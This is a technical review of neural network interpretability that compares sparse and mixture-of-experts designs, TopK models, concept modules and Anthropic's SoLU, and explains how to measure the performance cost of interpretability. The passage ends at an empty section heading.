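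A whole expert might be more readable than a neuron. Herbst and colleagues gave a language model 20 snippets of text on which an expert made its largest contributions, and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. A second model then used the description to pick out new snippets on which the expert was active. Most experts scored above 0.8 on this test, and the descriptions were often specific. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and another handles patent and legal citations. The method also made mistakes, such as describing one expert as responding to word endings in brand names and technical terms when it responded to tokens that follow prefixes such as "up" and "off".

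But these descriptions cover very little of what an expert does. The team processed 2 million tokens and kept the 40 strongest snippets for each expert. With even routing, an OLMoE expert would have handled about 250,000 of those tokens. Each description therefore covers only the expert's strongest activity, and anyone trying to rule out a dangerous function would need to know about the rest.

The same study took a small step towards traceability. For 30 OLMoE experts, the team wrote sentences in which the expert should, according to its description, promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word. But OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router had chosen the expert. The team calculated contributions from normal runs and did not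 remove the expert to see whether the model's prediction changed.

### MoE-X and the comparison on chess

Chess provides a better way to check neurons because researchers know the true state of the board. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on written records of games, one character at a time, and measured how well individual neurons tracked facts about the board. Their coverage score is the average, across these facts, of the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each one. Their reconstruction score measures how well someone can rebuild the board from the neurons.

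They included models designed for speed as well as their own design, MoE-X, and matched the number of active parameters:

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER (experts of one neuron) | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch (8 experts, 2 used) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
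| MoE-X (8 experts, 2 used) | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Switch, a standard mixture-of-experts design that Google researchers introduced for efficiency, improved both readability scores without increasing loss. This is the best result in any of these studies for an architecture designed for efficiency. PEER, another efficiency design, uses single neurons as experts and scored below the ordinary dense model on both measures. A developer who chose between the two on speed alone could therefore get a model that is either more or less readable than the dense one.

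Switch also had four times as many neurons in total as the dense model, and width matters a good deal because coverage again uses the best neuron for each fact. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a dense model with an MLP 16 times as wide as its input reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than anything in the table, though the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable. So it is unclear how much of Switch's gain comes from sparsity. One can reasonably reply that adding width with little extra compute is the reason to use experts.

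Yang and colleagues did not regard ordinary experts as good enough, because nearly every neuron inside a chosen expert is active. They made two changes in MoE-X. The experts use ReLU, which produces exact zeros, and the router prefers experts that will have few active neurons. Computing every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number. It treats the values entering the ReLU as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An expert with D neurons should then have about

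D × Φ(μ/σ)

active ones, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If an expert has 2,048 neurons and μ is 1.7 standard deviations below zero, for example, the router expects about 91 of them to fire.

ReLU was responsible for nearly all of the improvement. It cut the average number of active neurons 25-fold, from about 4,091 to 166. Without the new router, it raised one measure of readability, reconstruction, from 0.734 to 0.829, but barely changed the other, coverage, which went from 0.424 to 0.418. The new router without ReLU lowered coverage to 0.404 and left reconstruction almost unchanged. In the dense model, ReLU made both measures worse.

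The team also trained MoE-X on ordinary web text. This time it scored 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, which avoids picking only the best ones. A language model described each neuron and then judged which new passages would activate it. The small version of MoE-X, with 180 million active parameters, roughly matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small, and the medium version, with 555 million, did better.

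Making the experts readable lowered performance slightly in some comparisons but not in others. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, is lower for better models. On one collection of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 18.36 for a Switch model of the same size, but the medium MoE-X did better than Switch, at 14.78 compared with 15.43. On the LAMBADA test, Switch was slightly better at both sizes. MoE-X is therefore evidence that researchers can make a commercially popular design more readable with little loss of performance, at least in small models. It is much weaker evidence that they would get the same readability by waiting for commercial models to provide it, because the developers of those models had already given up the ReLU activations that produced most of the readability.

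### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug's design goes much further than commercial models in the number and size of its experts. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces each MLP with a very large pool of single neurons and selects a few for each token. The neurons have no activation function. If z is the incoming vector, the layer's output is the sum over the selected neurons of

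gᵢ × (wᵢⁱⁿ · z) × wᵢᵒᵘᵗ,

where gᵢ is the weight that the gating network gives to neuron i. Each neuron measures how strongly z points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of another.

Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so the gating network assigns each neuron a pair of keys, one from each of two short lists. A pool of 12,544 neurons needs two lists of 112 keys, so the network computes 224 scores instead of 12,544. In the largest models, the layer has 16 such pools and selects eight neurons from each, so under 0.1% of its parameters are active on any token.

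Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and reports lower perplexity than with dense layers or ordinary experts for the same number of arithmetic operations, though parts of the paper describe the results only as "competitive". The compute budgets were tiny by commercial standards. Schug also states that equal arithmetic does not mean equal running time on current hardware, so the gain might not hold in a data centre.

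The interpretability claim depends mainly on traceability. Once the gating network has chosen the neurons and their weights, the layer is a matrix multiplication. If a researcher also holds the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the whole calculation from the input to the final scores becomes linear, so it is easy to work out what each part contributed. But the nonlinear computation has moved into the gating network, so a researcher can see what the selected neurons did and still not know why the model selected them.

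Schug examined this in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. He treated the set of selected neurons, with their weights, as a "circuit" and looked for the most similar circuits in other stories. The nearest matches for "dog" included circuits for other animals, and those for the name "Max" included other names. The matches for "wore" were distant and had no obvious connection to it. He then took sentences such as "The turtle was", swapped in the circuits from a sentence about a different noun, and measured how far the prediction shifted towards the adjective that goes with that noun. The effects were moderate, and swapping all the layers at once had a much larger effect than swapping any single layer.

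This is a causal test, which most of the other studies lack. It shows that the selection of neurons affects factual predictions, but it analyzes whole sets of neurons, so it provides no evidence that each neuron has one meaning. There is also some reason to doubt that each does, because Schug's layer is closely related to PEER, which scored badly on chess. Yang and colleagues suspect that PEER scored badly because its paired keys stop experts from being selected independently. Schug's layer also uses paired keys, and his measurements show that neurons sharing a key tend to be active together. Nobody has yet scored the two designs on the same test, so the suspicion may be wrong.

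### Where the efficient and readable levels of sparsity differ

Developers and interpretability researchers both have reasons to want more experts. Herbst and colleagues got their cleanest results from a model that uses only 6% of its experts per token. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that experts in image models became more specific to one class of image as the number of experts grew.

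People who want speed and people who want readable neurons need different things from an expert. GPUs run experts more efficiently when they are large dense blocks, and a single expert has 768 neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 14,336 in Mixtral. *MoE-Prism* (2025) measured activity inside all 1,664 experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite to divide them into smaller ones. In the median expert, the most active quarter of the neurons carried only 67.9% of the total activation. In MoE-X, by comparison, about 4% of the neurons in the chosen experts were active at all.

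The gap may be even larger for top-k activations. Google's Spark Transformer activates 8% of its neurons, while the readable model of Korznikov and colleagues activates about 0.1%.

The sparsest model may not be the most readable. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of active neurons in their chess models, sparsity usually improved coverage, but the most extreme settings were not always the best, and they found the best level hard to predict. The effect of a given change on performance also depends on the architecture. Adding ReLU to the experts of MoE-X did little harm to its performance, but adding it to Schug's linear neurons raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1.

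## How to measure the interpretability tax

Researchers often say that a sparse model has "comparable performance" to a dense one. That can mean a gap too small to notice, or one so large that the sparse model performs no better than a dense model less than half its size. A developer deciding whether to use a sparse design needs the gap expressed in parameters and compute, the units of a training budget.

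Measuring it takes five steps:

1. Train a dense baseline on the same data, and tune it as carefully as the sparse model.
2. Choose what to hold equal: parameters, training compute, cost per query or loss.
3. Measure the remaining gap on held-out text and on tasks. Repeat some runs with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Convert the gap into the size or training compute of a dense model that would do equally well.
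5. Repeat at several scales, since the tax on a small model may be a poor guide to the tax on a large one.

The interpretability tax should be reported with a measure of how much easier the model became to understand, because a developer can always lower the tax by constraining the model less.

### What to hold equal

The choice of what to hold equal can decide the result before anyone trains a model.

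| Held equal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | Penalises mixture-of-experts models for their idle experts |
| Active or nonzero parameters | Flatters models whose idle parameters still take up memory, or whose scattered weights run slowly |
| Arithmetic operations in training | Flatters designs that suit GPUs badly |
| Cost per query | Hides extra training |
| Loss | Hides differences on tasks between models with the same loss |

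Counting only nonzero weights can understate the interpretability tax. In an extreme case, OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have few nonzero weights but need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

Holding loss equal is usually the most useful choice for a developer, because the comparison then shows how many more resources one design needs to reach the same loss. It also takes the most work, since a single pair of models will rarely reach the same loss. The team has to train several sizes of each design and compare the loss curves across sizes.

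Even at equal compute, a team must choose how to split the budget between model size and training text. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs found that the best size for an ordinary next-token model grew roughly as compute to the power 0.53, and as compute to the power 0.62 when they added a layer of labelled concepts. Testing both designs at the best size for the ordinary model therefore overstates the tax.

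The split between model size and training text also affects interpretability. In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), larger models detected labelled concepts more accurately, while models with more training text represented each concept in a way that better matched its label. A developer who chooses the split for interpretability may have to accept a higher loss, and the tax should include that increase.

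### Converting a loss gap into model size

A dense model's loss falls fairly predictably as the model grows. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who built a model called Chinchilla, fitted the losses of many dense models to a formula with a constant, a term for training data and a term for size. For a model with N parameters, the size term is

406.4 / N^0.34 nats.

With 10 billion parameters, N^0.34 is about 2,512 and the size term is 0.162 nats. Suppose a sparse model of the same size, trained on the same data, has a loss 0.01 nats higher. A dense model with that loss would have a size term of 0.172 nats, and solving for N gives about 8.4 billion parameters. The sparse design therefore raises the loss as much as removing 16% of the dense model's parameters would. To match the original dense model's loss, the developer would need a sparse model of about 12.1 billion parameters, assuming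 the gap stays at 0.01 nats as the model grows.

For a gap of δ nats, the calculation is

equivalent size = N × (1 + δ × N^0.34 / 406.4)^(−1/0.34).

The same gap is worth more in a larger model, because extra parameters have less loss left to remove:

| Actual size | Equivalent size with an extra 0.01 nats | Share of parameters lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.92 billion | 8% |
| 10 billion | 8.4 billion | 16% |
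| 100 billion | 69 billion | 31% |
| 1 trillion | 467 billion | 53% |

These constants are illustrative, since they describe one family of models on one kind of text, and loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the models used for the fit. A team that trains its own dense models at several sizes can read the equivalent size off its own curve instead. Still, the calculation is a useful check on any claim that a few hundredths of a nat are negligible.

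### Fixed, proportional and growing taxes

Researchers sometimes call a tax fixed when the gap in nats stays constant. By the table above, a developer would experience that as a growing tax, because the gap cancels 8% of a small model and about half of a very large one. It is clearer to describe the tax by the compute each design needs to reach the same loss:

multiplier = compute for the sparse model / compute for the dense model.

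A proportional tax keeps this multiplier constant, for example at 1.2. A growing tax increases it with scale, which is the most worrying case for anyone who wants to use the design in the largest models. A strictly fixed tax adds the same amount of compute at every size, so its share of total compute approaches zero as models grow.

Charts can make a proportional tax look negligible. Researchers often plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where a proportional tax appears as two parallel lines (strictly, only if loss follows a simple power law). In Madsen and colleagues' ordinary next-token models, loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.06. At that rate, making up a 1% higher loss takes about 18% more compute, and making up a 5% higher loss takes more than twice the compute, though the lines would still look close together.

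It also matters whether the tax adds compute to training alone or to serving as well. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. Suppose a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²² operations, and then serves 2 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10²². If the developer makes up for a tax by using a model 20% larger, training and serving together take about 1.0 × 10²² more operations. If training the original model for 20% longer would close the gap just as well, training takes 0.24 × 10²² more operations and serving takes no more than before. Serving overtakes training in total compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, so for a popular model the extra compute per query is usually the larger concern.

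### TopK language models

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applies a top-k activation to the vector each layer passes to the next, instead of to the neurons inside the MLP. For each token, only 64 of the vector's 1,024 or 2,048 entries stay nonzero. The last two layers remain dense, and the model becomes sparse gradually over the first 20% of training. The aim is for the model's own units to work like the features of a sparse autoencoder, so that nobody has to train one afterwards.

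The team trained dense and top-k models at two widths and three depths, on about 20 billion tokens each. The gap in nats is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities:

| Width | Layers | Dense perplexity | Top-k perplexity | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
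| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

Takahashi and colleagues call the increase in perplexity modest, but we can gauge its size against their own dense models, without any borrowed constants. At both widths, the 24-layer top-k model has a higher perplexity than the 8-layer dense one, so the top-k activation more than cancels the benefit of 16 extra layers.

The tax also grows with depth, while width makes little difference. Going from 8 to 24 layers improved the top-k models only about a third as much as the dense ones. This may be because deeper top-k models are also sparser. The last two layers are always dense, so 75% of the layers are sparse in the 8-layer model and 92% in the 24-layer model. Keeping this share constant would show whether depth itself increases the tax.

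In the same results, top-k models compare much better with dense models when the top-k models are wider. The 24-layer top-k model of width 2,048 slightly beats the 24-layer dense model of width 1,024 (11.63 compared with 11.76). Takahashi and colleagues intend developers to use extra width in this way and describe the increase in model size as moderate. But doubling the width at least doubles the number of weights in each layer, so the tax is 2x or more in parameters.

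In return, the units became more selective. In the sparse layers, a unit's activity was spread over the vocabulary as widely as if it responded equally to roughly 400 to 1,100 tokens, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 in the earliest layers of the dense model. That is a large improvement, but a unit that responds to several hundred tokens may still have more than one meaning.

### Sparse post-training of attention

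Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a finished model and make its attention sparse. In ordinary attention, every token takes in at least a little information from every earlier token. Each such link is called an edge. The method gives every edge an on/off gate and trains the model to

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ,

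where τ is a target that the researchers choose. If the loss rises above τ, the training procedure puts more weight on prediction, and if it falls below, more weight on closing gates.

The abstract reports that this can retain the original pretraining loss while leaving about 0.4% of edges. The targets were slightly above the original losses:

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Edges still active | Equivalent size on the Chinchilla constants |
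|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 114 million |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 3.9 billion |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that 0.04 nats is not trivial in a 7-billion-parameter model. Draye and colleagues also tested the sparse OLMo on some of the original model's benchmarks and report that it largely kept its performance. This is some evidence that the loss figure overstates the practical damage.

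These two rows can't show whether the tax grows with scale, because the researchers chose the gap in advance and measured how sparse the attention became at that gap. To find out, a team would need to repeat the training with several values of τ at each size and compare the loss at equal sparsity.

The baseline is also slightly too weak, because the sparse models received additional training and the original models did not. A dense GPT-2 with the same extra training on the same 64-token passages might have reached a loss below 3.48, which would widen the gap. The OLMo sequences were 512 tokens long, so neither experiment tests tasks that depend on information thousands of tokens earlier.

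The method made the model's behavior much easier to trace. For some tasks, researchers could account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer with up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components. Developers need to do the training only once and can apply it to an existing model, so trying the method takes less compute than trying designs that require pretraining from scratch. However, it leaves the MLP layers dense, so it does not make polysemantic neurons easier to interpret.

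### Guide Labs' concept models

Guide Labs makes the strongest claim for a low tax. Its main model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model: it fills in masked tokens within a block instead of always predicting the next one. The company adds a concept module between the last layer and the output. The module splits the final vector h into three parts,

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, u is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of every possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

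Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, compared models with and without the module at three sizes, for both next-token and diffusion models. They called interpretability a fixed tax because the two lines on their logarithmic charts were almost parallel, but in the terms used above the tax is roughly proportional.

The 2026 study by Madsen and colleagues is more careful because it counts the module's own arithmetic, trains both designs on the same data and runs a full learning-rate schedule for every model it compares. Part of the overhead shrinks with size because the concept library stays the same while the rest of the model grows. The module accounts for 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, 12% at 1.5 billion and about 4% in Steerling-8B.

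The evidence is weaker for the claim that the penalty stays fixed over three orders of magnitude of compute, and for the statement in a web summary by Madsen and colleagues that both designs improve at the same slope. Their appendix lists budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary models and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for the models with concepts, so the two ranges overlap over only one order of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but it can't extend the comparison because it has no ordinary counterpart.

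The interpretable models also have steeper slopes. The exponent changes from −0.060 to −0.070 in the next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in the diffusion models, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. If these trends continued, the gap would close as models grow, and the interpretable models would eventually win. Madsen and colleagues don't believe this. They attribute the steeper slope to the smallest models, which the concept library handicaps by taking up most of their parameters. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the experiment has not yet measured the tax at sizes where the handicap is small.

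The team also used its small models to forecast Steerling-8B's loss, predicting 2.61 nats where the model reached 2.72. That is a decent forecast for planning a training run, but it can't show that the tax is small. All the models used to make it included the concept module, and the error of 0.11 nats is larger than many of the taxes one would want to detect. By the Chinchilla constants, which apply only loosely to diffusion models, cutting a model from 8 billion parameters to about 2 billion would raise its loss by about the same amount.

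The remainder ε makes the low tax less surprising. Because ε contains whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original h, so the output layer of the finished model receives the same vector it would without the module. During training, the team sometimes drops ε to push more of the prediction through the concepts. When it removed ε altogether from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the loss was clearly worse throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36% (guessing gives 25%). The tax is therefore much higher for a model that must express everything through concepts than for one that may leave a remainder. The 2025 post describes a module with no remainder and reports almost no loss in performance, which is hard to reconcile with the later experiment.

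Comparisons between Steerling-8B and other companies' models can't settle how large the interpretability tax is. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 48.2 and DeepSeek 7B at 49.3, each of which used about twice as much compute. But its lead comes from two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five it averages 61.8, compared with 64.0 for LLaMA2 and 64.3 for DeepSeek. A late phase of training that included mathematics raised its score on one of the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K, from 14.0 to 44.4, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of training text. LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model that used about twice as much compute as Steerling-8B, averages 61.8 on all seven benchmarks.

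The most important check of the claim is to train the same model with and without the concept module, and no outside group appears to have done this. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses Steerling-8B independently, but it studies whether changing the model's concepts corrects medical errors and does not measure the tax.

After its late training phase, Steerling-8B uses at most 160 of its roughly 135,000 concepts for each token, so the concept layer is very sparse. But the 32 layers that compute h are an ordinary dense transformer. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, compares the design to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output. Readers can see that a concept such as "legal language" contributed to a word, but not which neurons detected it or how. The results are evidence that developers can attach a sparse, labelled layer to the end of a model with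 a small interpretability tax, but they don't measure the tax for making the computation before that layer sparse.

### Common errors in measuring the tax

Teams often spend more effort on the new design than on the baseline. Takahashi and colleagues tried several levels and placements of sparsity, but list a single learning rate for all their models. Madsen and colleagues used one learning rate for every model from 10 million to 5 billion parameters, with or without concepts. The best rate can differ with model size and design, so some of a measured gap may come from the choice of rate. A simple check is to train the dense baseline at half and at double the chosen rate. If its loss changes by as much as the claimed tax, the experiment can't yet establish how large the tax is.

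Testing at only one small scale is risky, even when the test is otherwise fair. Guide Labs tried two ways of choosing how many tokens to mask, using models of about 1.5 billion parameters. A schedule that masked more and more of the text did very slightly better, so the company used it for Steerling-8B. In the full run, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by roughly a quarter. The team traced the drop to the heavy masking, but nothing in the small experiment had suggested it would happen. An interpretability tax could also change with scale, and measuring it at two or three more sizes would at least show whether it is growing or shrinking.

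A constraint can also hurt performance on tasks more than the loss on held-out text suggests. Takahashi and colleagues conclude from their benchmarks that the top-k constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance", but on several of those benchmarks even the dense models scored close to chance, so there was little performance to lose. On WinoGrande, for example, which has two options per question, the largest dense and top-k models scored 53.2% and 52.3%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with about four options each, they scored 64.1% and 32.6%. Loss alone doesn't explain this gap, because the 8-layer dense model of the same width scored 58.1% with nearly the same perplexity as the 24-layer top-k model (11.22 compared with 11.63).

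## SoLU: Anthropic's attempt at interpretable neurons without a performance cost

In June 2022 Anthropic published a change to the transformer that it hoped would make neurons easier to interpret without making the model worse. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the change on models of up to 50 billion parameters, several times larger than Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. They reported its effect on performance as the size of a standard transformer that would perform equally well.

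Despite significant effort, Anthropic's team had learned almost nothing about the first MLP layer of any language model. They compared themselves to people who have to reverse engineer a program but also get to design the chip it runs on. A laboratory can choose an architecture that is much easier to analyse if it performs as well as the alternatives.

### How SoLU works

Many transformers at the time used an activation function called GeLU, which multiplies each neuron's input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that neuron's own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces it with a softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

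SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

The softmax gives each neuron a share, and the shares add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input leaves less for the others. For four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), each 4 gets a share of 0.476 and each 1 gets 0.024, since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) about 2.7. SoLU multiplies each input by its share, which gives (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The paper rounds this to (2, 0, 2, 0).

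SoLU shrinks a feature more when it is spread across several neurons. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same magnitude, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps about 95% of its strength, while an equally strong feature spread evenly over four neurons keeps 25%. This difference can push training toward giving features their own neurons.

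The only reason to use SoLU is interpretability, because it doesn't make a model more efficient. It makes small values smaller but not exactly zero, so a chip can't skip any computation, and the softmax adds a little more.

### What SoLU cost on its own

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models using it generally performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The performance loss was greater in larger models.

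If a SoLU model performs like an ordinary model with 50 to 70% as many parameters, it needs about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters as an ordinary model to match its performance. Generating each token would then take 1.4 to 2 times as much compute. Training would take about 2 to 4 times as much if the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model's size, because training compute then grows with the square of that size. These figures assume that the percentage stays the same as the model grows. The performance loss was greater in larger models, so the true increases could be higher.

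Elhage and colleagues did not think developers would accept worse performance in exchange for interpretability. In a footnote, they note that anyone can design an interpretable model if performance doesn't matter, for instance by replacing the network with a linear regression. They add that a small loss of performance might be worth a large gain in interpretability. But the largest models already cost millions of dollars to train, and a company would have to spend millions more to get the same performance, which they called "a tough sell, even if the interpretability improvements were dramatic".

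That was a prediction about companies, and the paper gives no example of one that considered trading performance for interpretability and refused. The prediction still led the team to look next for an interpretable architecture that didn't reduce performance.

### Performance with an added LayerNorm

The team recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard transformer component that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, giving the result a fixed overall size. The team's intuition was that this would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier.

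Anthropic trained SoLU and ordinary models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters. At every size, the SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large, and at 50 billion parameters the figure was 1.01. In most cases, the loss differed by no more than about 0.01 nats. Neither type was consistently better across seven sets of test questions. SoLU did better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

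The comparison put SoLU at a disadvantage in one respect, because the team used training settings it had chosen for ordinary models and never tuned them for SoLU.

In another respect, the comparison may have been too easy on SoLU, because the ordinary models didn't have the extra LayerNorm. If that component would also improve an ordinary model, it could be offsetting part of the performance loss from SoLU. The team did train one ordinary 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm, but used it to study neurons rather than to compare performance. Measuring the effect of SoLU itself on performance would require comparing SoLU and ordinary models that both have the LayerNorm.

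Models with equal scores can also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) tested SoLU and GeLU models by stitching, or joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear layer. Performance fell further when SoLU layers fed into a GeLU model than when GeLU layers fed into a SoLU model. The paper takes this as a sign that the two kinds of layer differ in what they can express, and notes that ordinary performance tests don't easily reveal the difference. The models had only three or four layers, so the result may not apply to large ones.

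### The blinded test of 660 neurons

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, three Anthropic researchers judged 660 of them without knowing which model each came from. At each of five model sizes, from 1 layer to 64, they judged 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary one. The remaining 60 came from the ordinary 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm added.

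For each neuron, a judge typically spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern in 20 passages of text on which the neuron fired strongly. The judge marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

In models of up to 40 layers (12 billion parameters), SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. Some of that gain may have come from the added LayerNorm, because an ordinary model with a LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary model without one and the SoLU model. One judge, less willing to ignore weak firings, found a larger gain, from about 20% to 60%.

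At 64 layers, the shares were 33% for the ordinary model and 42% for SoLU. With 60 neurons in each group, the difference is five neurons, which could easily be chance. The drop in SoLU's share from about 60% to 42% is harder to attribute to chance, although it depends on a single model.

Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank. They suggest that larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a judge can't recognise in two minutes. But harder concepts would probably lower the ordinary model's share too, and it hardly changed at 64 layers. They also suggest that something about training very deep models weakens SoLU's effect. In its larger models, the team also split each layer across several chips and applied the softmax separately on each one, so a neuron competed only with others on the same chip. Informal tests suggested that this made little difference.

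The team learned something about how language models work from the readable neurons. In early layers, many neurons join tokens into words or identify which sense of a token applies. For example, one neuron fires on "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of them fires on the English word. Middle layers contain more abstract neurons, including one that responds to numbers only when they count people. Late layers turn words back into tokens. One neuron there fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers". In a one-layer model, the researchers could check a neuron's meaning against its effect on the model's output. They found one that fires on base64, which encodes data as random-looking letters and digits, and confirmed that it raises the probability of more base64 text.

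Elhage and colleagues did not think that making every neuron this clear would be enough for anyone to understand the whole model. GPT-3 has millions of neurons, so someone would still have to organize millions of descriptions before drawing conclusions about its behavior.

### How LayerNorm lets hidden features through

The team came to suspect that the LayerNorm restored performance partly by allowing superposition again. An example with eight neurons shows how this could happen. Suppose feature A has a dedicated neuron, neuron 5, while an equally strong feature B is spread over neurons 1 to 4. The table leaves out LayerNorm's learned scale and shift.

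| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 on neuron 5 | 2.6 on neuron 5, −0.4 on the rest |
| B | (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.44 on neurons 1–4 | 1 on neurons 1–4, −1 on the rest |
| A and B | (2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 0, 0, 0) | 2.5 on neuron 5, 0.17 on neurons 1–4 | 2.6 on neuron 5, −0.3 on neurons 1–4, −0.5 on the rest |

When B is present without A, SoLU reduces it to 0.44 on each neuron, about an eighth of what A would have. LayerNorm then enlarges the whole vector, so later layers receive B as strongly overall as they would have received A. When A is also present, the gap between B's neurons and the idle ones shrinks from 2 to about 0.2, so B almost disappears.

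This matches the paper's hypothesis that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate when they are present, and features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when none of the first kind are active. The researchers examined neurons before the LayerNorm, where the spread-out features are small and easy to overlook.

The mathematics also shows that the LayerNorm undoes part of SoLU's design. Because LayerNorm gives the same result if every entry is multiplied by the same positive number, the denominator of the softmax cancels out:

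LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x × exp(x)).

The researchers chose the softmax so that neurons would suppress one another, but this suppression changes only the activations they inspect, not the model's output. The exponential still exaggerates large values relative to small ones, which may be why features continued to line up with neurons.

One of the researchers tested this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand text examples by whether they fitted this pattern, and compared the neuron's activations before and after the LayerNorm. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm. The team had the same impression from various other neurons. The test was informal and not blinded, but the effect seemed to the team too large for bias to explain.

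Elhage and colleagues describe these results as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis. Performance fell when they discouraged superposition and recovered when they allowed it again. The LayerNorm might also have helped as they first intended, by correcting the scale of the activations, so they claim only that hidden features explain at least part of the recovery.

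### Why Anthropic lost confidence in its test

The judges in the blinded test saw only the passages on which a neuron fired most strongly. A neuron could therefore pass if it responded strongly to music, even if it also responded weakly to chemistry and tax law. Anthropic's toy-model work, published later in 2022, found such neurons in small networks, where nearly all of a neuron's largest activations came from one feature and its smaller ones came from a mixture of features.

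Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the SoLU paper saying that the test is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for designs like SoLU that try to make strong activations cleaner.

The rise from 35% to 60% is good evidence that SoLU made the strongest activations of many neurons easier to describe, but weak evidence that 60% of the neurons had only one meaning.

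### Gwern's objection and the replies

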